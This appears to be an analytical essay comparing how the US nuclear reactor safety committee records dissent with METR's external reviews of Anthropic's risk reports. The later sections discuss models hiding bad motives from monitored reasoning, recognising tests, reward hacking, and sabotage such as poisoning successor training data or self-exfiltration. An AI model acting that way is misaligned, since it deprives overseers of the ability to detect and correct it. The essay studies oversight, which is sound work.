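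If a letter contains recommendations, the NRC's staff explain in writing what they will change or why they won't. According to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026), the commissioners settle any remaining disagreement. The committee reported that the NRC had fully adopted, or would fully adopt, about 85% of its recommendations from the 2023 fiscal year, and the rest partly. The staff evidently take the letters seriously, but the committee produced these figures itself, and "partly" could mean anything from a small change to nearly full adoption.

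### How many votes a decision needs

Under the ACRS bylaws of March 2026, an ordinary decision needs a majority of the members at the meeting, while a major decision needs a majority of all current members. A committee of ten needs at least six members present for a quorum. If only six attend, four can settle an ordinary matter, but all six must agree on a major one. If one of the ten has a conflict of interest, the committee counts as having nine members for that matter, so five votes are enough for a major decision.

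The bylaws don't list which decisions are major. Any member can propose that a decision is major. If there is doubt, the chairman rules, but the committee can overrule the chairman. A chairman who strongly favours one side of a controversial question should let the vice-chairman run that part of the meeting.

A letter should name any members who took no part, but the bylaws don't require it to report the vote count. Unless members who voted against it append comments, a letter that passed six to four can look the same as a unanimous one. The committee could easily fix this by printing the count.

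### What a member who loses the vote can do

Suppose a metallurgist on the committee thinks a draft letter is too confident about a cracked weld. She must first make a "good-faith effort" to persuade the other members to consider her view and add to the letter. If that fails, she has until the following Wednesday to submit written comments. The committee's staff show the comments to the other members, who may endorse them, and then attach the comments to the letter.

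Requiring a dissenting member to argue her case before she appends comments is sensible, because one more sentence in the panel's letter might satisfy her. It also lets the majority answer her objection in the letter, though the bylaws don't require this.

If the committee decides not to write a letter, a member has nothing to attach comments to, but she may send her personal views to the commissioners or the NRC's staff, as long as she makes clear that they are not the committee's advice. She may also tell a journalist that she disagrees with a letter, but she shouldn't reinterpret what the committee meant by it.

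The rules were somewhat different in the ACRS bylaws of July 2021.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the committee advises | The Commission and Congress | The Commission |
| Members needed for a meeting | Half | More than half |
| Where topics come from | Several sources, including the members' own ideas | Legal duties and requests from the Commission |
| What an applicant may check in a draft | Proprietary or sensitive material | The same, plus facts |
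| Additional comments | The author must be named | No explicit rule on naming the author |
| A safety concern the committee won't take up | A member may write an individual report, and others may sign it | A member may send personal views, without using committee resources for the technical content |

The last change could matter most. Under the old rule, commissioners could see how many members shared a concern. The new bylaws don't mention other members signing a colleague's comments, and a part-time member who has to do the technical work without the committee's resources may not bother to write any.

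The 2026 bylaws also give the committee's executive director considerable power. The director helps keep discussions within the committee's permitted scope and checks proposed bylaw changes for "agency acceptability" before members receive them. *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) describes the director as a senior member of the NRC's staff. An employee of the agency that the committee advises can therefore influence what the committee discusses.

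### Why the letters are public

In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, later known as Fermi 1. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The AEC had set up the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). The physicist Edward Teller, who had led an earlier version of the committee, compared it to a traffic cop, unpopular but necessary. No law required the AEC to publish the committee's advice.

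The ACRS told the AEC privately that there was "insufficient information" to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It also doubted that the companies could resolve its concerns on their timetable, and recommended more experiments with reactors of this type.

Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, told the agency's congressional oversight committee about the report. The AEC would show Congress the report only if Congress kept it confidential, and the committee refused. Michigan's governor also asked for the report and didn't get it. In August the AEC voted three to one to allow construction, with Murray against, but required the companies to resolve the safety concerns before they could run the reactor.

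The AEC argued that publication might make its advisers less candid. Congressional staff replied that it was unreasonable to assume experts would change their findings because the public could read them. In 1957 Congress wrote the ACRS into law, required it to review every application for a commercial power reactor, and made its reports public unless they contained classified information.

The AEC's argument has some merit, and the National Academies keep their reviewers' comments confidential for a similar reason. But secrecy let the AEC approve a reactor without publicly explaining why it disagreed with its own experts. An outside reviewer who is allowed to report only to an AI developer is in the same position as the ACRS was in 1956.

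Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, after a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant. The committee had complained about missing evidence, so the accident doesn't show that the committee predicted it. The committee was right to ask for more evidence about a new type of reactor, whether or not anything later went wrong.

Most of the committee's meetings are now at least partly open. Bowen and colleagues found that over four recent fiscal years, 55% were fully open, 38% were partly closed to protect proprietary information, and 7% were fully closed.

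### Disagreements with the NRC's staff

Terrestrial Energy, which is developing a molten salt reactor, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to review its principal design criteria, the basic safety requirements that a design has to meet. An NRC summary from spring 2025 records the committee's objections to the criteria. The committee considered part of the proposal premature because the final design wasn't complete. It also wanted the criteria to be public because they are the foundation of a safe design.

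The committee sent its letter on Terrestrial Energy on 21 April and the NRC replied on 10 June, according to a list of letters (ACRS, 2025). A year later, Petti described what seems to be the same dispute to the commissioners, without naming the company. He said a company with secret criteria wanted to depart from accepted standards for its technology, and the NRC's staff "didn't agree with us". He would have had no problem with the request if similar reactors were already running, but this was the first of its kind.

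The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, added that engineers should set the criteria first and then design a plant to meet them. He feared that some companies were doing the reverse. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, thought that changing the criteria to suit the design might sometimes be appropriate for a new technology.

Petti acknowledged that the staff could still say no later. He thought it was better to say no early, which is the stronger position because a company can change a drawing much more cheaply than a building. But the staff may have had good reasons to wait, since a company that hasn't finished its design can't yet supply all the evidence.

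### Approving a design with an unsolved problem

A letter can support a design and still raise a serious concern. NuScale, an American company, designed a small reactor whose cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. In some accidents, water boils off and condenses elsewhere without its boron. If enough of this water flowed back into the core, the chain reaction could restart.

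The problem was easy to miss because it involved several parts of the plant. ACRS's *Report by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* explains that the committee reviewed such problems together instead of chapter by chapter.

In July 2020 the committee told the NRC there was "reasonable assurance" that the reactor could run without undue risk. But its letter, quoted in World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*, also listed unfinished work that might significantly affect the risk. The committee asked to check that work later, including NuScale's plan for preventing a surge in the chain reaction.

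NuScale later added holes and slots to a structure above the core so that the boron would mix better, according to the NRC. When the company sought approval for a more powerful version, the committee found that the changes addressed its concerns and recommended approval in 2025. The committee improved the design without blocking it, but this worked partly because NuScale needed another approval.

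The NRC's own experts also argued about the boron problem. In one NRC document, a reviewer agreed with a critic that the problem was discovered late in the process, but pointed out that NuScale and the staff had since analysed it.

### When an NRC employee disagrees

The NRC has long had formal ways for its staff to dissent. An employee asked to approve a document can refuse and give written reasons, which the agency calls non-concurrence. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of people who weren't involved in the decision then examines the opinion, and a senior manager decides what to do.

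The ACRS acted as the panel in a long dispute about steam generators. Thousands of thin tubes in these generators separate the reactor's radioactive water from the water that becomes steam. Inspectors pass an electrical probe through each tube, and a crack changes the voltage of the signal. Under the "voltage-based" repair criteria, a plant could keep using some cracked tubes if the voltage was below a limit. An NRC engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, objected that many weakened tubes might leak at once in an accident.

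NRC staff drafted a response to Hopenfeld's arguments, and the ACRS commented on it in October 1997. In July 1999 the committee declined to review a later draft because it had no further comments or concerns, according to Larkins's *Latest Draft of the Differing Professional Opinion Consideration Document* (1999).

A group of ACRS members then examined the dissent. The committee talked with both Hopenfeld and the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and in 2001 it endorsed the group's report, NUREG-1740. One member, William Shack, took no part, according to the committee's letter, which the NRC published.

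The group didn't reject the repair criteria, but it agreed with Hopenfeld that the NRC needed to better understand some of the dangers, including how damage might spread from tube to tube after a steam pipe broke. The NRC added the group's points to its plan for work on steam generators, and the research took years.

The committee had no remaining concerns when it read the staff's answer, but found some when it examined the dissent. A panel that reviews a dispute should therefore hear from the dissenter directly. The process was also very slow, with more than three years between the committee's first comments and its report. A plant can keep running with cracked tubes during that time.

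### Does the committee cause long delays?

Commissioner Douglas Weaver, who has worked for both the NRC's staff and the industry, told the committee in June 2026 that people had seen its reviews as "running the gauntlet". The reviews came at the end of the process, so they added directly to the wait for a licence.

Emche and colleagues heard similar complaints when they interviewed more than 35 people, including current and former committee members. They wrote for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors. Most interviewees thought the committee could be valuable, but a majority wanted narrower and shorter reviews. The interviews are good evidence that the process frustrated people, but they can't show how many months of delay it caused.

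Emche and colleagues also proposed that members briefly explain their questions and tie each one to a regulation. This would discourage questions asked out of idle curiosity, but some hazards aren't covered by a regulation yet. In 1966 the committee warned that the industry had paid too little attention to planning for emergencies, and the warning eventually led to new rules. A member who had to cite an existing rule would have found it harder to give that warning.

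Bowen and colleagues calculated the delay between the staff finishing an advanced draft of their safety evaluation and the committee issuing its letter.

| Type of approval | Time to the committee's letter | Share of total licensing time |
|---|---|---|
| Six permits for reactor sites (average) | 2.4 months | 5.3% |
| Eight licences to build and run reactors (average) | 2.5 months | 2.9% |
| Permit to build the Hermes reactor | 3.1 months | 12.7% |
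| Permit to build the Hermes 2 reactor | 1.4 months | 9.8% |

These figures leave out work done before the draft was ready. One project in Texas involved 22 subcommittee meetings, and preparing for them must have taken the staff and the company a lot of time. But the figures may overstate the delay, because the staff needed time to finish their evaluation whether or not the committee recommended changes.

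At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, one of the six sites, the committee may have accounted for up to 24% of the total time, compared with an average of about 3.5% at the other five. But the committee had asked the staff to say more about explosions from transport accidents on the Mississippi River, and the applicant had to supply further analysis, so some of the delay went into improving the safety evaluation.

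The committee cost between $5.4 million and $6.3 million in each of the four years that Bowen and colleagues examined, or roughly $183,000 to $245,000 per report. That excludes the time that companies and NRC staff spent on its reviews, which may have cost as much or more. Richard Meserve, one of the three authors, used to chair the NRC, so he isn't a disinterested judge of its procedures, but critics can check the dates.

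Starting the review earlier removes much of the problem. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits parallel reviews, better management and the committee's involvement with cutting some permit reviews by up to eight months. The paper doesn't separate their effects, but it weakens the case for removing the committee to save time.

### Who decides what the committee reviews

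Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, cut the committee's work to the legal minimum and directed it to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". Halnon told the commissioners that the committee had already been getting more efficient and that the order sped this up. It has gone from nine or ten subcommittees to three, and he said it probably wouldn't now review some subjects it had written about before the order.

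Few people would want the committee to review the tenth copy of a reactor as thoroughly as the first, but it is harder to settle who should decide when a review is unnecessary. In 1974 the AEC asked Congress to let its commissioners decide. A year later the new NRC proposed letting the committee decide. Congress adopted neither proposal.

Bowen and colleagues prefer the 1975 version. Commissioners know less than the committee about many technical questions, and would probably rely on staff who might not want their work checked. They also worry about political pressure, because President Trump had dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause. The Fermi case supports their view, since the agency hid the committee's doubts in 1956 and might not have asked for its opinion at all if it had had a choice.

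The main argument against letting the committee decide what to review is that experts aren't always good at limiting their own work. Halnon recalled that when he joined, every member read a document to decide whether the committee needed to review it. Now one member reads it and makes a recommendation, which seems a better solution than handing the choice to the commissioners.

The committee has also begun to do more in private. The 2026 bylaws let members meet the NRC's staff in closed sessions to discuss matters the agency hasn't yet decided. The two groups held one in March 2026 about draft rules that followed from the executive order, according to NRC minutes. Bowen and colleagues point out that another order, under which the White House reviews draft rules, may conflict with the committee's duty to work in public.

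In July 2026 the ACRS published its letter on a large revision of the NRC's rules, after several closed sessions in the previous six months. The committee supported the revision "at a high level" but warned that the speed of the work could leave contradictions. It also found a possible gap in the guidance on estimating how much radiation a reactor could release in a severe accident. The guidance didn't make clear whether a company had to consider a power surge with no emergency shutdown, which in some small reactors could be much worse than a loss of cooling.

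The public could read these warnings, unlike the committee's advice on Fermi 1. But the committee ended the letter by saying it was not requesting a response, so the NRC's staff could leave the gap in place without explaining why.

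## How AI safety reviews record disagreement today

Two international groups survey research on AI safety, much as the IPCC surveys climate research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one of these surveys, the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and the writers control the text, and a panel of government nominees advises them. Governments don't have to approve each line, so the writers can leave a dispute unresolved. In the January 2025 edition, they wrote that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI, some consider it likely, and others consider it a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. They did not say how many experts hold each view.

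The UN's scientific panel on AI has a duty to document disagreement, yet its July 2026 report states only a "broad consensus". The panel may well have reached one, but a government can't learn from that phrase how many experts disagreed or what they thought. A short list of disputed points would have met the duty without weakening the consensus.

Neither group examines a particular company's models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, does the closest equivalent to the ACRS's review of a single reactor when it reviews risk reports from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In four reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but disputed part of the argument or evidence.

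| Review | METR's view of the risk | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low | Whether a model could hide bad motives without reasoning about them in writing |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Whether Anthropic's tests would catch misbehaviour |
| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Very low | Whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion |
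| November 2026: automated research by Anthropic's models as of 15 July | Low | Whether Anthropic had already crossed an early-warning threshold |

### The first review

In 2025 Anthropic argued that Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

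METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates the main claims separately on whether Anthropic supplied enough clear information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. For the claim about hidden reasoning, METR had enough information and mostly agreed, but found a significant fault in the argument. The IPCC's confidence scale would have merged these judgements into one word.

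METR's summary calls the risk of catastrophic sabotage "low", while its detailed conclusion calls it "very low". Without a scale that defines these terms, readers can't tell whether the difference matters.

The review began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft of its report, including the passages it planned to redact. METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model during training for writing about deception in its reasoning. Such penalties could train a model to leave its motives out of its written reasoning without changing them.

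Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is perhaps the best evidence in the review that outside questions help. The first answer could have been wrong without anyone being dishonest, and someone who read only the published report could not have checked it.

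Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with those of employees who hadn't seen them, but it interviewed only one such employee before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote its own review of the report at the same time, and Anthropic gave METR a draft of that review. The draft probably helped METR, because an internal team knows where to look for problems. But METR received it early in its work, which makes the two reviews less independent. As with expert elicitation, it would have been safer for METR to write down its own judgement before reading the draft.

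Anthropic addressed many of METR's criticisms before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant, some of them new. The negotiation improved the report, but people who read only the published review can't see most of the mistakes Anthropic corrected.

### The disputes left open in 2025

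Opus 4 could reason in writing before it acted, and monitoring systems could check that reasoning. Anthropic argued that the model could effectively hide a bad motive only if it kept its plan to do so out of that reasoning, which Anthropic considered very unlikely given the model's limited abilities. METR replied that a model might not need a plan, because training could make it "instinctual" to leave such motives out, just as a person can avoid an embarrassing subject without deciding to.

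Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affects how much the safety tests are worth. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how confidently it could rule it out, because recognising a test may be simple enough for a model to do without any written reasoning.

A related dispute was about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the hacks it caught, and found that hacks in the model's code and mentions of hacking in its reasoning had become rarer at the same rate. It argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide its behaviour.

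METR did not find this convincing. Suppose the monitors catch 100 hacks and 100 mentions early in training, and ten of each later. The model may have mostly stopped cheating, or it may have become equally good at hiding both signs. The two rates can't show which happened unless someone knows how quickly a model would learn to hide each sign.

Anthropic also cited experiments in which auditors looked for a fault that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The auditors found it, but METR wasn't surprised, because the fault was broad and easy to trigger. METR thought the result was weak evidence that auditors would catch a rare or subtle fault.

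The third significant issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR pointed out that current systems might conceivably manage such sabotage if a company took no precautions. Anthropic could largely resolve the issue by describing the steps a model would need to take and the precautions against them.

Resolving the dispute about hidden motives requires testing the method. METR suggested measuring whether models, including one specially trained for the task, can tell tests from ordinary use. It also proposed testing Anthropic's monitors on models that researchers had made to misbehave.

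METR still thought sabotage was unlikely, partly because earlier models hadn't caused such problems and partly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough. That was reasonable for Opus 4, but the second argument weakens as models become more capable.

### Would the tests catch misbehaviour?

Anthropic sent METR two versions of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. This time METR published a review of each and recommended reading the first review, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. Readers could therefore see METR's objections to the report as it stood before Anthropic had a chance to address them, a clear improvement on 2025.

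METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions (those its developers didn't intend) was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning the share of misaligned behaviour that the assessment's tests catch.

Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem. If the tests would catch such a problem 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If the tests would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%. So two reviewers who agree that the tests found nothing serious can still disagree greatly about what that result means.

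METR had two reasons for doubt. The model might have recognised some tests and behaved better in them. METR also noted some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. The second reason is stronger because the assessment is known to have missed something, although testers may well look harder for serious problems than for mild ones.

In the full review, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of the model, including preliminary results from unreleased tests. A reviewer with its own data doesn't have to rely entirely on evidence the developer chose.

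METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This is useful evidence, especially about problems that would show up quickly in ordinary use, but Anthropic couldn't have had this evidence when it decided to release the model. Weeks of ordinary use also provide little evidence about sabotage that a model would attempt only inside an AI company, or that nobody would notice until later.

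### Accepting a conclusion but not the evidence for it

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also considered whether its models could automate research and development. If AI could do research without people, dangerous technologies might advance faster than anyone could make them safe. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

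METR agreed with the conclusion, but judged in its May review that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. Much of the problem was a survey on the model's use. METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

The sample was too small to rule out substantial disagreement. If a company asks 15 of its researchers whether a model could replace them and all 15 say no, up to about 18% of all its researchers could still plausibly say yes, even if the 15 were chosen at random. If 18% would say yes, the chance that 15 randomly chosen researchers would all say no is about 5% (0.82 to the power of 15).

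The answer options were also too coarse. On a yes-or-no question, someone who thinks the model can do 80% of a researcher's job gives the same answer as someone who thinks it can do 5%. METR objected to the survey's framing as well, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. In the example, replacing 15 noes with 14 noes and a blank hardly changes the statistics, unless the person who didn't answer would have said yes. The mistake is more worrying as a sign of how carefully Anthropic handled the evidence, and readers can't find it from a summary.

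METR's broadest criticism was that the argument focused on full automation. AI could greatly speed up research while people still did the most important parts, and that could also be dangerous.

METR agreed with the conclusion in Anthropic's report because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. In the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion.

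A majority vote on the conclusion would have hidden this disagreement. "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be true, but someone who read only that would think Anthropic had proved its case. This also matters for the next model, because a poor method that gives the right answer now may give the wrong one once models are more capable.

### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

By November 2026, the dispute was about the partial automation that METR had raised in May. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it if two things are true:

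- It observes or expects progress in its models' overall abilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

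METR was right about the wording. If a reactor pipe is safe up to a pressure of 2 units and an imprecise gauge reads 1.97, "below the limit" is accurate, but an operator needs to know how close the reading is to the limit.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because a company sets such a threshold low enough to leave time to act before the danger becomes serious.

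METR published its own estimate of the acceleration the same day. The estimate used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, all relative to progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
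|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, with private evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to treat the difficulty of the tests. Brinsa notes that METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The interval is therefore too narrow to represent everything METR was unsure about, so METR's overall judgement is more useful.

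METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. By this guess, if the rate of progress had doubled, AI would have raised it from 1 to about 1.8, and other causes, such as hiring, would account for the rest.

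In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still spend weeks waiting for a training run, so the company's models won't necessarily improve 12 times faster.

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her argument is strong if the threshold requires only that AI plausibly explains a doubling of the rate of progress. Its weakest point is the baseline, because Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much, and METR acknowledged that progress in its comparison period may have been unusually slow. If the fastest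 earlier rate was 25% higher than METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure is only a 1.6-fold increase under Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic soon made much of this dispute irrelevant. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones.

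### Differences within METR's team

Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that progress was likely about twice as fast as before, but Brinsa reports that the team wasn't unanimous. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, since the ACRS's rules don't require that committee to print a vote count.

But "most" can mean nine out of ten or six out of ten, and readers can't tell whether the others thought progress was faster or slower. Someone who estimates 1.3 and someone who estimates 3 would both disagree with "about twice", but in opposite directions. A list of each person's estimate, without names if necessary, would fit on one line and would be especially helpful when outsiders can't examine the evidence themselves.

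Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This slightly strengthens the team's conclusion, because people who change their minds after seeing new evidence are less likely to have just found what they were looking for.

### What the redactions hid

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers".

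METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists some of the missing material: key intermediate measures, estimates of how much better Anthropic's algorithms had become, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks could determine whether progress keeps accelerating or soon slows down.

The redactions may matter more because experts could interpret the evidence differently. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. The public data support anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and readers can't tell whether the private data clearly support two or whether METR made a difficult judgement that another team might have made differently. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

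Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. The second reason has some merit, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make the danger worse. But outsiders need the same information to judge the danger, so Anthropic can't be the only one to decide what to redact.

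Redaction doesn't always cause this much trouble. In 2025 Anthropic's redactions were relatively small, and it marked each one in the public report. It also asked METR to comment publicly on whether they were justified, whether they balanced secrecy and openness reasonably, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found them reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of evidence it had withheld about the differences between its models.

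METR made a similar disclosure in a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort to write, and it lets readers know when they should worry about redactions.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published in September, Cotra argued that private judgement is a poor basis for safety standards. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Checking a company's accounts in private can work because accountants already agree on most of the rules, but with AI, other researchers need to see the evidence to work out what the rules should be.

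Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment. He suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which would let someone outside the company and METR read it.

### Who controls the process

Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator and could reverse that choice. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to more. Several evaluators are better than one, but a developer that picks them all can still favour the ones it finds easiest to work with.

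According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. For the November assessment, METR's team spent a little over eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 140 person-days, fewer than the 210 that two teams of five would spend in meetings alone during a thorough earthquake study.

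METR got more access than it expected, including scores for unreleased models and time with the researchers who could explain them. But Anthropic could decline individual requests. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, midway through the project. METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know that nobody outside the company has checked the division.

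Anthropic's power over what METR publishes has varied from one review to the next.

| METR's review | What Anthropic could do to the text | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage risk | Review it before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | Made no changes |
| September 2026, test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment risk | Veto it or redact any part | Made no redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
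| November 2026, acceleration | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic published the September summary in its report on the model, and METR (2026) explained how the editing had worked. In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that Anthropic's comments hadn't changed any of their conclusions. They called the review relatively lightweight because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

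A company's veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften a criticism in advance. Under the November terms, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. That gives Anthropic a reason to redact less.

Funding creates less of a conflict of interest for METR than for many auditors. METR relies on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and can't accept donations from employees of the leading developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing from those companies. One member of the November team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict check that person's work.

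Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for financial auditors.

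METR's record suggests that it isn't only trying to please Anthropic, since it called the company's evidence inadequate and revealed that Anthropic had redacted most of the best material. But METR has also accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk in all four reviews. The models may have posed little risk, or METR may find it easier to criticise an argument than to tell a company that its model is dangerous. Four reviews of fairly similar models aren't enough to tell which. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

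Gyges's strongest argument is that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators inside an AI company to government supervisors inside a bank, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The NRC's staff have to answer the ACRS's recommendations in writing, whereas METR can't compel Anthropic to answer. Anthropic has still often answered METR by revising its reports, and has done so more openly since METR began reviewing both versions.

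The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel that can send regulators a reasoned alert if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a serious risk. The European Commission can then demand documents from the developer and arrange its own tests. The developer doesn't choose the experts and can't veto an alert. But the Act itself has no rule for recording minority views, and leaves the panel's procedures to the Commission.

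### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

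All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

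Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information, and a researcher can break it while trying to give an outside reviewer an honest picture. Outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share.

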